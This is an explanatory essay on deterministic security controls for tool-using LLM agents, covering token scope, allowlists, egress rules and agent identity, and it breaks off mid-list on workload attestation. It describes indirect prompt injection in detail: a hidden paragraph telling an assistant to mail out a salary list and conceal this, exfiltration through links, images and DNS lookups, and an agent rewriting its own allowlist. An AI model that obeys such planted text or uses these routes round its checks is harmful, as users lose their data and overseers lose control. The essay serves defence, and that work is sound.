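# Deterministic Controls for LLM Agents: Identity, Token Scope and Audience, Tool Allowlists and Egress Control

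## How a tool-using agent can be turned against its user

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent combines an LLM with ordinary software that runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds the results back to it. Deterministic controls are rules that ordinary software outside the model enforces on those actions. They determine which account the agent acts under, which services accept its credentials, which operations it may call and which outside addresses it may contact. They are called deterministic because the same call under the same policy and circumstances always gets the same decision.

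Agents need deterministic controls because they read text that strangers wrote, and a model can mistake that text for instructions. Someone who controls the text may then direct what the agent does.

### The agent loop

Suppose that Ana, an office worker, asks her company's assistant to find the third-quarter report in the file store and email a summary to her colleague Ben. The assistant then goes through these steps:

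1. The software puts the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and Ana's request into one text, the prompt, and passes it to the model.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a named operation with arguments, such as `search_files("third-quarter report")`. So far this is only text, and nothing has happened in the file store.
3. The software reads the call, adds the credential that the file store requires and sends the request.
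4. The software appends the result, a list of matching files, to the text and runs the model again on the whole.

The loop goes round again to read a file, and again to send the email, until the model writes a closing answer to Ana.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) writes one turn of the loop as `a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )`. The next action a_t is a sample from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of all earlier actions and their results, and any memory M that persists between sessions. The contents of a file that the agent has opened are part of Tr, so they are input to the next action along with Ana's request. The formula has no separate term for text that the model should read but not obey. The sampled action is only a proposal, because the software in step 3 accesses the file store and can refuse to carry out the action.

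### Ana's assistant and the planted file

The assistant has three tools and two credentials. Each credential is an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of a limited, temporary permission.

| Tool | What it does | Credential the software uses |
|---|---|---|
| `search_files(query)` | Lists matching files | A file-store token that reads every file Ana can read |
| `read_file(file)` | Returns the text of a file | The same file-store token |
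| `send_email(to, subject, body)` | Sends a message | A mail token that sends to any address in Ana's name |

One of the search results is a supplier's document that someone in purchasing saved to the same folder as the report. A paragraph below its figures, in white type on a white page, tells any assistant that processes the file to open the salary list and the pending contracts, email their text to an address outside the company, and then finish the summary without mentioning any of this.

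The attacker only had to write that paragraph. They have no account, password or token at the company, and they want the text of files they cannot open. When the assistant reads the document, step 4 puts the paragraph into the model's input. If the model follows the paragraph, it next proposes a `read_file` call for the salary list and a `send_email` call to the outside address, and it still gives Ben his summary. The tools support both calls and the tokens permit them. The software hides the tokens from the model, but this doesn't stop the attack because the attacker never needs to hold one.

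*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which began with a message containing a hidden prompt. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot searched for sensitive information, encoded it and hid it in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Ana's assistant is more exposed because it can send mail itself, so the attacker doesn't need her to click anything.

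Theft is only one possible goal. *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for enforcing security at the boundary of an agent's system, also lists putting untrusted values into arguments that should be trustworthy, changing a system's state without a trusted request, and persisting in ways that affect later sessions. A subtler attacker might plant a sentence saying that Ben's email address has changed. The assistant would then do the job Ana gave it but send the result to the wrong person.

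### Why instructions and data share one channel

The model receives everything the software collects as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments (unrelated to access tokens). Developers put markers between the parts, and companies train their models to give more weight to the developer's and the user's words. This training makes the model less likely to obey an instruction in a file, but the model can still do so.

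The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. SQL injection is an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A prompt has no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an NCSC official who thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have as complete a fix.

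A developer also can't strip out every instruction that arrives in data, because agents need some of them. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant whose user tells it to follow a recipe from a website. The assistant should act on "Bake at 350°F" even though a stranger wrote it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model must also take direction from a tool's documentation in order to use the tool. Ana's report might say that the revised figures in an appendix replace those in the main text, and a good summary would use the revised figures.

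### Injection, jailbreaking and overreach

In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data that the agent reads, and the model follows them against the user's interests. Siu and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and require both that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The paragraph in the supplier's document meets both conditions, while the recipe is harmless because it meets only the first. Siu and colleagues reserve the term *direct* prompt injection for an authenticated user who tries to override the developer's instructions, such as a customer who tells a service agent to ignore its orders and explain the company's pricing algorithm.

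Jailbreaking also starts with the user, but its target is the model's safety training. The user words a request to get something the model should refuse everyone, such as directions for weaponizing anthrax. A model that resists jailbreaks well still gives Ana little protection, because the planted paragraph contains a request to send an email with some text in it. Office assistants send such emails routinely, and this request is a problem only because it came from someone other than Ana.

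An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker present. In a hypothetical example from Siu and colleagues, the cooking assistant is supposed to order ingredients, but it notices that the recipe recommends a particular pan and adds a new skillet to the cart without being told to. Ana's assistant might likewise share the summary with the whole finance department, or paste in a full spreadsheet where three sentences would do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the credential, which gives the agent a person's access without the judgment that person normally uses to limit it.

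A developer who wants to improve the model has to treat these as separate problems, but the mail server cannot distinguish them. It receives a well-formed request with a valid token whether a stranger, Ana or nobody in particular prompted the request.

### The confused deputy

Computer security called this situation the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in its own directory, (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory.

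The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy then considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would not be enough, because SYSX holds other sensitive files and will hold more. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff granted the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His remedy is the capability, a reference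 that identifies one file and authorizes its use. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own legitimate authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. Ana's assistant fits this definition. Her two tokens correspond to the licence, the salary list to the billing file, and the supplier's document to the file name that the user typed. The file store, like the operating system, allows the request because the authority is valid. Siu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where a logged-in user gets forbidden data through an agent with greater permissions than their own, such as when an employee asks an HR agent for everyone's salary. That is closer to Hardy's story, in which the culprit was a legitimate user of the compiler, but the broader use is common, and *Kairos*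 applies the term to injected instructions.

The comparison understates Ana's risk. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data through web requests, the ambiguity with a traditional deputy is about whom it is serving, while with an agent it is about what the user meant. Hardy's culprit also controlled only one argument of one operation, whereas whoever wrote the planted paragraph can try to influence every argument of every call, in plain English and without knowing the tools' names.

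The Record, reporting on the NCSC's warning, says that the traditional fixes for a confused deputy do not apply to LLMs. This seems right about the model, since no one can make it keep two sources of authority apart, but it would be too pessimistic about the whole system. Hardy changed what authority his compiler held and how it had to exercise that authority, rather than teaching it to recognize suspicious file names, and the owner of an agent can do the same.

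### Design principles from the 1970s

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, three of which apply directly to agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Ana's task needs one report and one recipient, but her tokens cover every file she can read and every possible address. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, notes that when an agent has tools, a manipulated prompt can cause wrong actions and not just wrong text, and that broad or long-lived permissions make this worse. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app's developer knows what it will do and can request permissions in advance, whereas the permissions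 an agent should have depend on a request the user has not yet typed.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses any access that isn't explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to put Ben on a list of permitted recipients, the email fails and Ana complains within the hour. With a list of forbidden recipients, an email to an attacker whose address was left off goes through and nobody notices.

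*Complete mediation* means checking that every access to every object is authorized. A check on `send_email` achieves little if the agent can also run a shell command that sends mail. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Reusing an earlier decision is suspect because the permission may have changed since.

A *reference monitor* performs such checks. Anderson (1972) described it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which was concerned about malicious users with legitimate access to a shared computer. Whenever a program refers to data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the reference against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the mechanism, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.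 A commercial operating system of the day did not meet them, because its checks lapsed whenever the supervisor program was running. Counting the supervisor as part of the monitor did not solve the problem, since the supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

The same three requirements work as a checklist for agents. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats every credible action-level defence as a reference monitor between the model and its tools. In this view, a side channel is a failure of complete mediation, and a policy written by an LLM makes verifiability harder to achieve. In Ana's assistant, the monitor belongs at step 3 of the loop, between the proposal and its execution.

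### The parties in OAuth

Ana's tokens come from OAuth, the common standard for letting a program use a person's account at a service without giving it their password. OAuth involves three parties besides Ana.

The *client* is the program that requests access, here the assistant's software, which runs the loop and holds the tokens. The model is not a party. The *authorization server* signs Ana in, asks for her consent to the access and issues an access token to the client. The *resource server* holds the data or provides the service, and checks the token on each request. Ana's assistant uses two resource servers, the file store and the mail service, which may both rely on the company's single authorization server.

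A token can specify which service it is for (its audience) and which operations it permits there (its scope), but neither identifies what Ana asked for. Millstone and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarize the issues of one engineering project but holds a credential that can read many. The server treats a read from any of those projects as valid, even though only one project is part of the organization's job.

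### The working assumption

To apply strict rules only when an injection occurs, a system would need to know which piece of text led to a given call. Siu and colleagues define a function that would identify that text, but they present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice to stop hoping for a fix, reduce the risk and impact, and reconsider using an LLM where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

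Millstone and colleagues turn this into an engineering rule. They treat the agent as untrusted and assume it can propose any call with any arguments it can express, whether because of an attack, a fault in the model or the ordinary pursuit of a task. Their guarantees hold whatever the cause. An agent under this assumption is a *compromised agent*, meaning that its owner treats every call it proposes as if the attacker had chosen it. The attacker still cannot rewrite the policy, forge the agent's identity or reach a tool by a path that avoids the checks. *Kairos* sets similar limits and excludes harm that an agent does through its reply alone, such as giving Ana a false sales figure.

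To judge a control, we assume that an attacker picks every call Ana's assistant makes and ask what they could still do, even though most of its calls will be innocent. The assistant currently has three tools, two broad tokens and no monitor, so the attacker could read any file that Ana can read and send it to anyone in her name.

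## What a deterministic control guarantees and on what conditions

Suppose the company puts three controls around Ana's assistant. A monitor at step 3 of the loop lets `send_email` through only if the recipient has a company address. A narrower file-store token grants read access only to the finance folder, which holds the report and the pending contracts but not the salary list. A network rule lets the assistant's software connect only to the file store and the mail service. The attacker still chooses every call the assistant proposes, but fewer of those calls take effect.

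### The bound

Let P be the set of calls that the policy permits, C the set that the services accept with the agent's credentials, and N the set that the network can deliver. A call executes only if it belongs to all three sets, so every executed call `a` satisfies `a ∈ P ∩ C ∩ N`.

| Proposed call | In P? | In C? | In N? | Executed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the third-quarter report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
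| Read the salary list | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Email an outside address | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email the pending contracts to Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The formula does not include the model. A planted paragraph can change which calls the assistant proposes, but it cannot enlarge any of the three sets, however it is worded.

Calls that are harmless alone can do damage together, as reading a file and sending an email do, so the worst case is a maximum over sequences:

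`W = max harm(a_1, …, a_n), where every a_t ∈ P(Tr_{t−1}) ∩ C ∩ N`

P depends on Tr, the record of earlier calls and results, because a policy may permit a call and later refuse it. With the three controls in place, the worst an outsider can do is make the agent read everything in the finance folder and mail it to Ana's colleagues, or send them false figures in her name. That could be expensive, but the outsider receives no file. If the attacker works at the company, the same controls allow much more harm, because one of the permitted addresses is theirs.

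A bound can hold without preventing the harm the owner cares about. Suppose the company keeps the network rule and drops the other two controls. The assistant still contacts only two company services, but the salary list reaches the attacker because one of those services is the mail server, which delivers anywhere. The rule limits the assistant's connections but not who ends up with the list. Even a well-chosen policy usually leaves some in-policy harm, meaning harm that an attacker can do entirely through permitted calls.

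### What a one per cent failure rate becomes

A probabilistic defence, such as safety training or a classifier that screens incoming text, depends on how a model behaves. It makes harmful calls less likely, but they can still execute.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability `p`, all `k` attempts fail with probability `(1 − p)^k`, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability `1 − (1 − p)^k`. At `p` = 1%, this probability first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt and is about 63% after 100 attempts. Reducing `p` to 0.1% lowers the probability after 100 attempts to about 10%, but it reaches about 63% again after 1,000 attempts.

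Attackers can make many attempts with little effort. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports its safety tests of that model, Anthropic points out that a single payload in a public web page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise argue that if a monitor is itself a model and correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

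But real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula's prediction with what testers measured. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The others are from Anthropic's system card. All the figures are for models without Anthropic's optional safeguards, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some of its own.

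| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% of scenarios | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 31% of scenarios | 11 of 129 (9%) |

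The formula's estimate is too high in every row, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so for the same average p, fewer scenarios are broken when some are easy and others hard than when all are equally hard.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on a graphical interface with extended thinking on, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the others, which averages to 0.54%. An owner can't tell from the average which kind of deployment they have.

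### Attackers who adapt

Attempts are also dependent in ways that help the attacker. Someone who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so p rises with each attempt. An attacker can also reuse a successful attack unchanged on other targets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable to some of them, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks that had succeeded against the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time.

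*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using an attack chosen and tuned for each. Most of the defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The original tests mostly replayed fixed lists of old attacks or ran generic attack software with little computing power. Two of the defences reword the prompt, one by marking off the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's stock attacks had success rates as low as 1% against them. Nasr and colleagues then ran a search in which a language model kept proposing variations on the most promising attacks, and the attack success rate rose above 95% for both defences. One successful attack presented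 the malicious steps as a validation that the user's own task required, so repeating the task gave no protection. In Ana's case, the supplier's document might say that company policy requires the assistant to register a copy of each summary with an outside address before sending it.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with ample computing power, and they warn that their figures are not comparable between defences. The 90% figure therefore does not predict what a disgruntled supplier would achieve, but it does mean that a near-zero score against a fixed list of attacks is little evidence of how a defence would perform against a determined attacker.

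Models have improved since then. On a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rate for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, was 16.5%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the attacks predate Opus 5, so nobody had adapted them to it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports higher average success rates than the Opus results. It covers undefended models, including old ones such as GPT-4o-mini. An LLM judge found that 19.6% of attack runs had compromised the agent, while a rule-based check found 15.4%.

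The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, thinks that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific injections. The test results support the claim of improvement, but they can't show that general prevention is impossible, because that would take an argument covering every possible model.

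Anthropic got its best result in the browsing tests when it added a probe that flags suspicious incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls. With both in place, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and this bound holds only for attackers like those in the test.

### The same allowlist in a prompt and in a proxy

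*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares telling a model which tools it may use with enforcing the same list in ordinary software. The experiment uses 507 tools in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers. Each tool has a tag, such as payments or analytics, and each agent's role covers only some of the tags.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the tool that best fits the request lies outside the agent's role. In one, someone claiming to be the CFO tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund. Three models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, the model saw all the tools from both domains, between 71 and 182 of them, with no guidance. In the second, the prompt also listed the authorized tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy, a program between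 the agent and the tool servers, enforced the restriction.

| Model | Unauthorized calls, no guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Allowlist in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so they would be the same for any model and any wording. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy reads the role from a signed token and returns only the tools for that role. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the role again. Against a compromised agent, this second check matters more than hiding the tools, which Uppala mainly emphasizes. An attacker who knows the name of a refund tool can have the agent call it even if it never appears in the list.

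The middle column needs more caution. Uppala required the models to call a tool on every task, so they could not decline. In a further test they could decline, and 100 of the requests could not be satisfied with authorized tools. With the allowlist in the prompt, Haiku made no call on 99% of those requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The two tests used different requests, but much of Haiku's 11.5% may come from the forced choice. Uppala also tried only one prompt template, and none of the three models was among the strongest available in May 2026. Finally, the pressure in Uppala's tests came from the user's request, whereas for Ana's assistant it comes from a file.

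The proxy had mixed effects on legitimate requests. Across 140 of them, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the prompt allowlist to 82.1% with the proxy, Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%, and Haiku's stayed near 19%. The proxy never refused an authorized call, and Uppala attributes the differences to the change in the list of tools the models saw. The median delay was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

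### Four premises, and how each can be false

Uppala's guarantee applies only if nobody has stolen the key that signs the role tokens or tampered with the tool registry. The general bound has four premises, and real systems have violated several of them.

Every action with an outside effect must pass through the check. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which the app loaded an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data. The request for the image sent the data to the attacker. Suppose Ana's chat window also loads images, and the assistant ends its reply with one whose address contains the text of a contract. The monitor at step 3 doesn't check the reply, because a reply is not a tool call. The network rule doesn't block the image request, because the request comes from Ana's own computer.

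A monitor can also observe every action and still lack the information needed to tell safe actions from harmful ones. An agent that operates a browser proposes clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can hardly distinguish a harmless button from one that sends money. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where the effect of a click is visible.

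The agent must not be able to choose its identity or edit its policy. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could write to its own settings file. An injected prompt could make it add malicious commands to the list of commands that ran automatically. The allowlist would then permit the attack while working as designed. Similarly, a proxy that took the agent's role from an argument written by the model, such as `role="CFO"`, would let an attacker choose the role.

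The policy must also match what its owner intended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. It correctly enforced its list of commands exempt from approval, but its developers had mistakenly included `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. The command starts by looking up the computer's name. An injected prompt could make the agent ping a name that belonged to the attacker and contained a secret key, and the lookup would send the key to the attacker.

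Such errors become more likely when the right policy changes with each request. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then asks for a summary of the issue. The second request needs different permissions, and by then the agent has read text written by strangers. If a model writes the new policy from everything it has read, an attacker can try to influence the policy too.

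Finally, the enforcing code must be correct. If the monitor only tests whether an address ends in `corp.example`, the domain of Ana's company, it will accept `thief@notcorp.example`. Anderson wanted monitors small enough to verify because of errors like this. A programmer can thoroughly test a short comparison of addresses, or even prove it correct, but nobody can do that for a language model's judgement of whether an email looks suspicious.

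When one of these premises is false, a deterministic control fails every time, so anyone who discovers the `notcorp.example` trick needs only one attempt. An owner can therefore never be certain of safety, but repeated attempts affect the two kinds of defence differently. As long as the premises hold, a deterministic control blocks the ten-thousandth forbidden call just as it blocked the first, and if one proves false, correcting the code or the list closes that hole for everyone.

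### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Some policies can't be enforced even when all four premises hold. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) identified which ones are beyond any monitor that watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

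Schneider treats an execution as a sequence of steps, σ. Writing ok(σ) for "this execution is acceptable", an enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each execution on its own. A program complies if ok(σ) is true of every execution it can produce.
2. Later steps cannot repair a violation. If ok is false of an opening sequence, it is false of every continuation.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

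Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each requires that some specified bad thing never happens. "No email goes to an outside address" is a safety property because the monitor can identify the step that would violate it. "Ben eventually receives the summary" is not one, because the email might still come however long he has waited, and a monitor that can only stop actions cannot make the assistant send it. The bound therefore does not guarantee that Ana's work gets done.

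The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a policy. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because the monitor can't stop time from passing. Later researchers showed that monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as halt the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

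A policy may depend on history, as in Schneider's rule "no Send after FileRead". The monitor for this rule has two states, so it needs one bit of memory. It allows everything until the first file read, and after that it blocks every send. This would have stopped the theft of the salary list, but also Ana's task, which is to read a file and then send an email.

The owner wants no email to reveal the salary list. Whether an email does so depends on what it would have said if the list had been different, which means comparing two executions. This kind of requirement, called noninterference, fails Schneider's first condition, so no monitor of this type can enforce it exactly. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies it, such as the rule against sending after reading. Refusing more actions never violates a safety property, and a monitor that refuses every action enforces all of them.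 However, a stricter rule also blocks some legitimate work.

Schneider also notes a gap between the word in a rule and the actions it has to cover. "Send" has to include every way to send a message, and there may be many, some of them deep in the system. In Ana's case, nobody had listed the image in her chat window as a Send.

His result also supports the intersection in the bound. When several monitors run together, they enforce the conjunction of their policies, so the mail monitor, for example, needs no rules about folders. Each monitor can stay simple, and a different team can maintain each one.

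### Google's case for model-based layers

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that fixed rules are too coarse to be enough on their own. A rule lacks context, so it may block a legitimate action or allow a harmful one that its author didn't foresee. In their example, which is close to Ana's task, an agent sends an email after reading a document. The email may contain a summary the user wanted or stolen data, and a simple static rule struggles to distinguish the two.

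Díaz and colleagues therefore propose two layers. In the first, a policy engine outside the model checks each action against rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The second consists of model-based defences: training on examples of attacks, classifiers that look for instructions hidden in data, and models that predict whether a plan will end badly. They concede that the second layer cannot give absolute guarantees and is inadequate on its own for critical or irreversible actions.

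The argument works against "no Send after FileRead", but the policy engine in the same paper can enforce more precise rules. One of its sample rules stops an agent from emailing outsiders after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. If the company treats suppliers' documents as suspicious, that rule lets the summary go to Ben and blocks email to the outside address. The crude rule fails Ana because it ignores who receives the email and where the file came from, both of which ordinary software can check.

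In some cases, the facts available to a rule are still the same for the good action and the bad one. Ana may ask the assistant to reply to the supplier with the agreed figures, and the planted paragraph may contain an instruction to send the supplier other figures from the same folder. The recipient and the source are the same, so a rule can only allow both, refuse both or require Ana's confirmation. Díaz and colleagues are right that a model which understands the request could help here.

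Their paper reports no measurements, and in an abstract for the same work Díaz and Olive (2025) call it an "aspirational framework", so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Christodorescu and colleagues cite tests of Progent, a language for writing rules about tool calls, in which attack success fell from 41.2% to 2.2% without loss of useful work. This suggests that fixed rules need not make an agent much less useful. Anthropic's tests show that model-based layers can also greatly reduce attack success. In the browsing scenarios, its probe and classifier cut the attack success rate against the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%.

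Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat the probe and the classifier independently. If each missed 1% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 would get past both. But an attacker who optimizes a single text against both will look for cases where both fail, and the work of Nasr and colleagues suggests that defenders should expect this.

The two layers are safe to combine if the model-based layer can only refuse calls. Its errors then either block some legitimate emails or let through calls that the rules already permitted, so the bound still holds. Relaxing the rules because the classifier scores well would be a mistake. If Ana's company lets the assistant email any address because a model now screens outgoing messages, sending the contracts to the attacker goes from impossible to unlikely, and repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds.

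## Agent identity and delegated authority

The set C in the bound contains the calls that services accept with the agent's credentials, and its size depends largely on whose identity those credentials represent. When Ana's assistant asks the file store for the third-quarter report, it can make the request as Ana, as itself on Ana's behalf, or as itself alone. Ana can get her report in all three cases, but the choice matters when the planted paragraph makes the assistant request the salary list, which Ana is allowed to open but the assistant has no reason to.

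### Acting as Ana, for Ana or as itself

An access token can carry signed statements called claims. The `sub` (subject) claim names the person or program whose access the token represents. The `act` (actor) claim names a party using that access on the subject's behalf.

| Arrangement | Names in the token | Log entry after the theft | Permissions that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation (the assistant acts as Ana) | `sub`: Ana | Ana opened the salary list | Ana's, within the token's scope |
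| Delegation (it acts for Ana under its own name) | `sub`: Ana, `act`: the assistant | The assistant opened the salary list for Ana | Ana's, which the file store can narrow to those the assistant also has |
| Service account (it acts as itself) | `sub`: the assistant | The assistant opened the salary list | The assistant's |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the standard that defines `act`, describes an impersonating program as indistinguishable from the user within the limits of the token. If the salary list leaks, the log will show Ana's name, though she never asked for the list and may struggle to prove that. The file store also cannot block the assistant without blocking her too.

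People often let agents impersonate them without meaning to. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes users who give agents their passwords and developers who run agents under their own accounts on their own computers. The organization then loses non-repudiation, the ability to show who took an action in a way that person cannot plausibly deny.

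With delegation, the file store has two names to work with and can require both parties to have permission:

`allowed = permissions(Ana) ∩ permissions(assistant) ∩ scope(token)`

If the company gives the assistant access only to the finance folder, the assistant's request for the salary list fails, even though Ana could open the file herself. But the standard defines only how to record the two names and, as *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) points out, leaves enforcement to whoever builds the service. A file store that checks `sub` and ignores `act` gives the assistant all the access Ana has within the token's scope, just as impersonation would, except that the company may get a better log.

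A service account suits work that isn't done for a particular user, such as indexing the file store every night. It is a poor fit for a shared assistant, because the account needs access to everything any of its users might legitimately want. An intern could ask for the salary list and get it, as in the HR example from Siu and colleagues, unless the assistant's software checks who is asking. The log also would not name the intern.

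Still, a service account limited to the finance folder would keep the assistant from reaching the salary list if it followed the planted paragraph, and impersonation would not. A company worried mainly about outsiders might reasonably prefer the service account until its file store can check `act`. Delegation suits Ana's assistant better in the long run. NIST recommends something close to delegation, in which agents have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, with a link to the user or system that operates them.

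### Vendor, application, instance and model

"The assistant" can refer to several things, and a rule that grants it the finance folder has to pick one.

| Level | Example | Usual evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The firm that sells the assistant | Control of a web domain | Which product is calling |
| Application | The assistant as the vendor publishes it | A registration with the authorization server | Which copy is running, and who runs it |
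| Running instance | The process that serves Ana on one company server | A short-lived document issued after checks on that process | What the model has read |
| Model | The language model that proposes the calls | The software's record of which model it used | Which agent, user or task the model was serving |

Assigning permissions to the model is a poor choice. One model can propose calls for thousands of agents with different owners, and the company can replace the model behind Ana's assistant without changing which files the job requires. The file store also never communicates directly with the model, so it has to rely on the software to report which model proposed a call.

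Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organization. For Ana's assistant, it makes sense to assign permissions to the application, since every instance does the same job, and to log which instance acted so that an investigator can find it.

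A name in a prompt is not evidence at any of these levels. Writing "You are the company's office assistant" in the standing instructions only influences the model's output. A name the model writes in an argument has the same weakness as `role="CFO"` in the proxy example, and a name in a request header is little better, because any program can send the same characters. The file store needs something an impostor cannot produce, usually a signature made with a key that only the right program holds.

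### How a program proves its identity

The right program still needs a way to get that key. Developers often paste a long-lived key into a configuration file, and NIST warns that such keys end up unprotected there and in notes and logs. Anyone who finds the key can use it, so having it does not prove identity. The risk is greater when an agent can read files, because an attacker can plant text that tells the agent to hand over the file containing the key.

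Workload identity removes the need to store a first secret. A workload is a running piece of software, such as the process behind Ana's assistant. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a framework for giving workloads identities that other software can verify cryptographically. SPIRE, which implements it, relies on *attestation*, meaning checks on the environment in which the software runs. A typical deployment works like this:

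1. A SPIRE server checks each machine that joins, for example by verifying a signed statement from the cloud provider about which machine it is.
2. The assistant's software asks a helper program on the same machine for an identity. It gives no name or password. (SPIRE calls the helper an agent, but it contains no language model.)
3. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, which account it runs under and which software image it came from.
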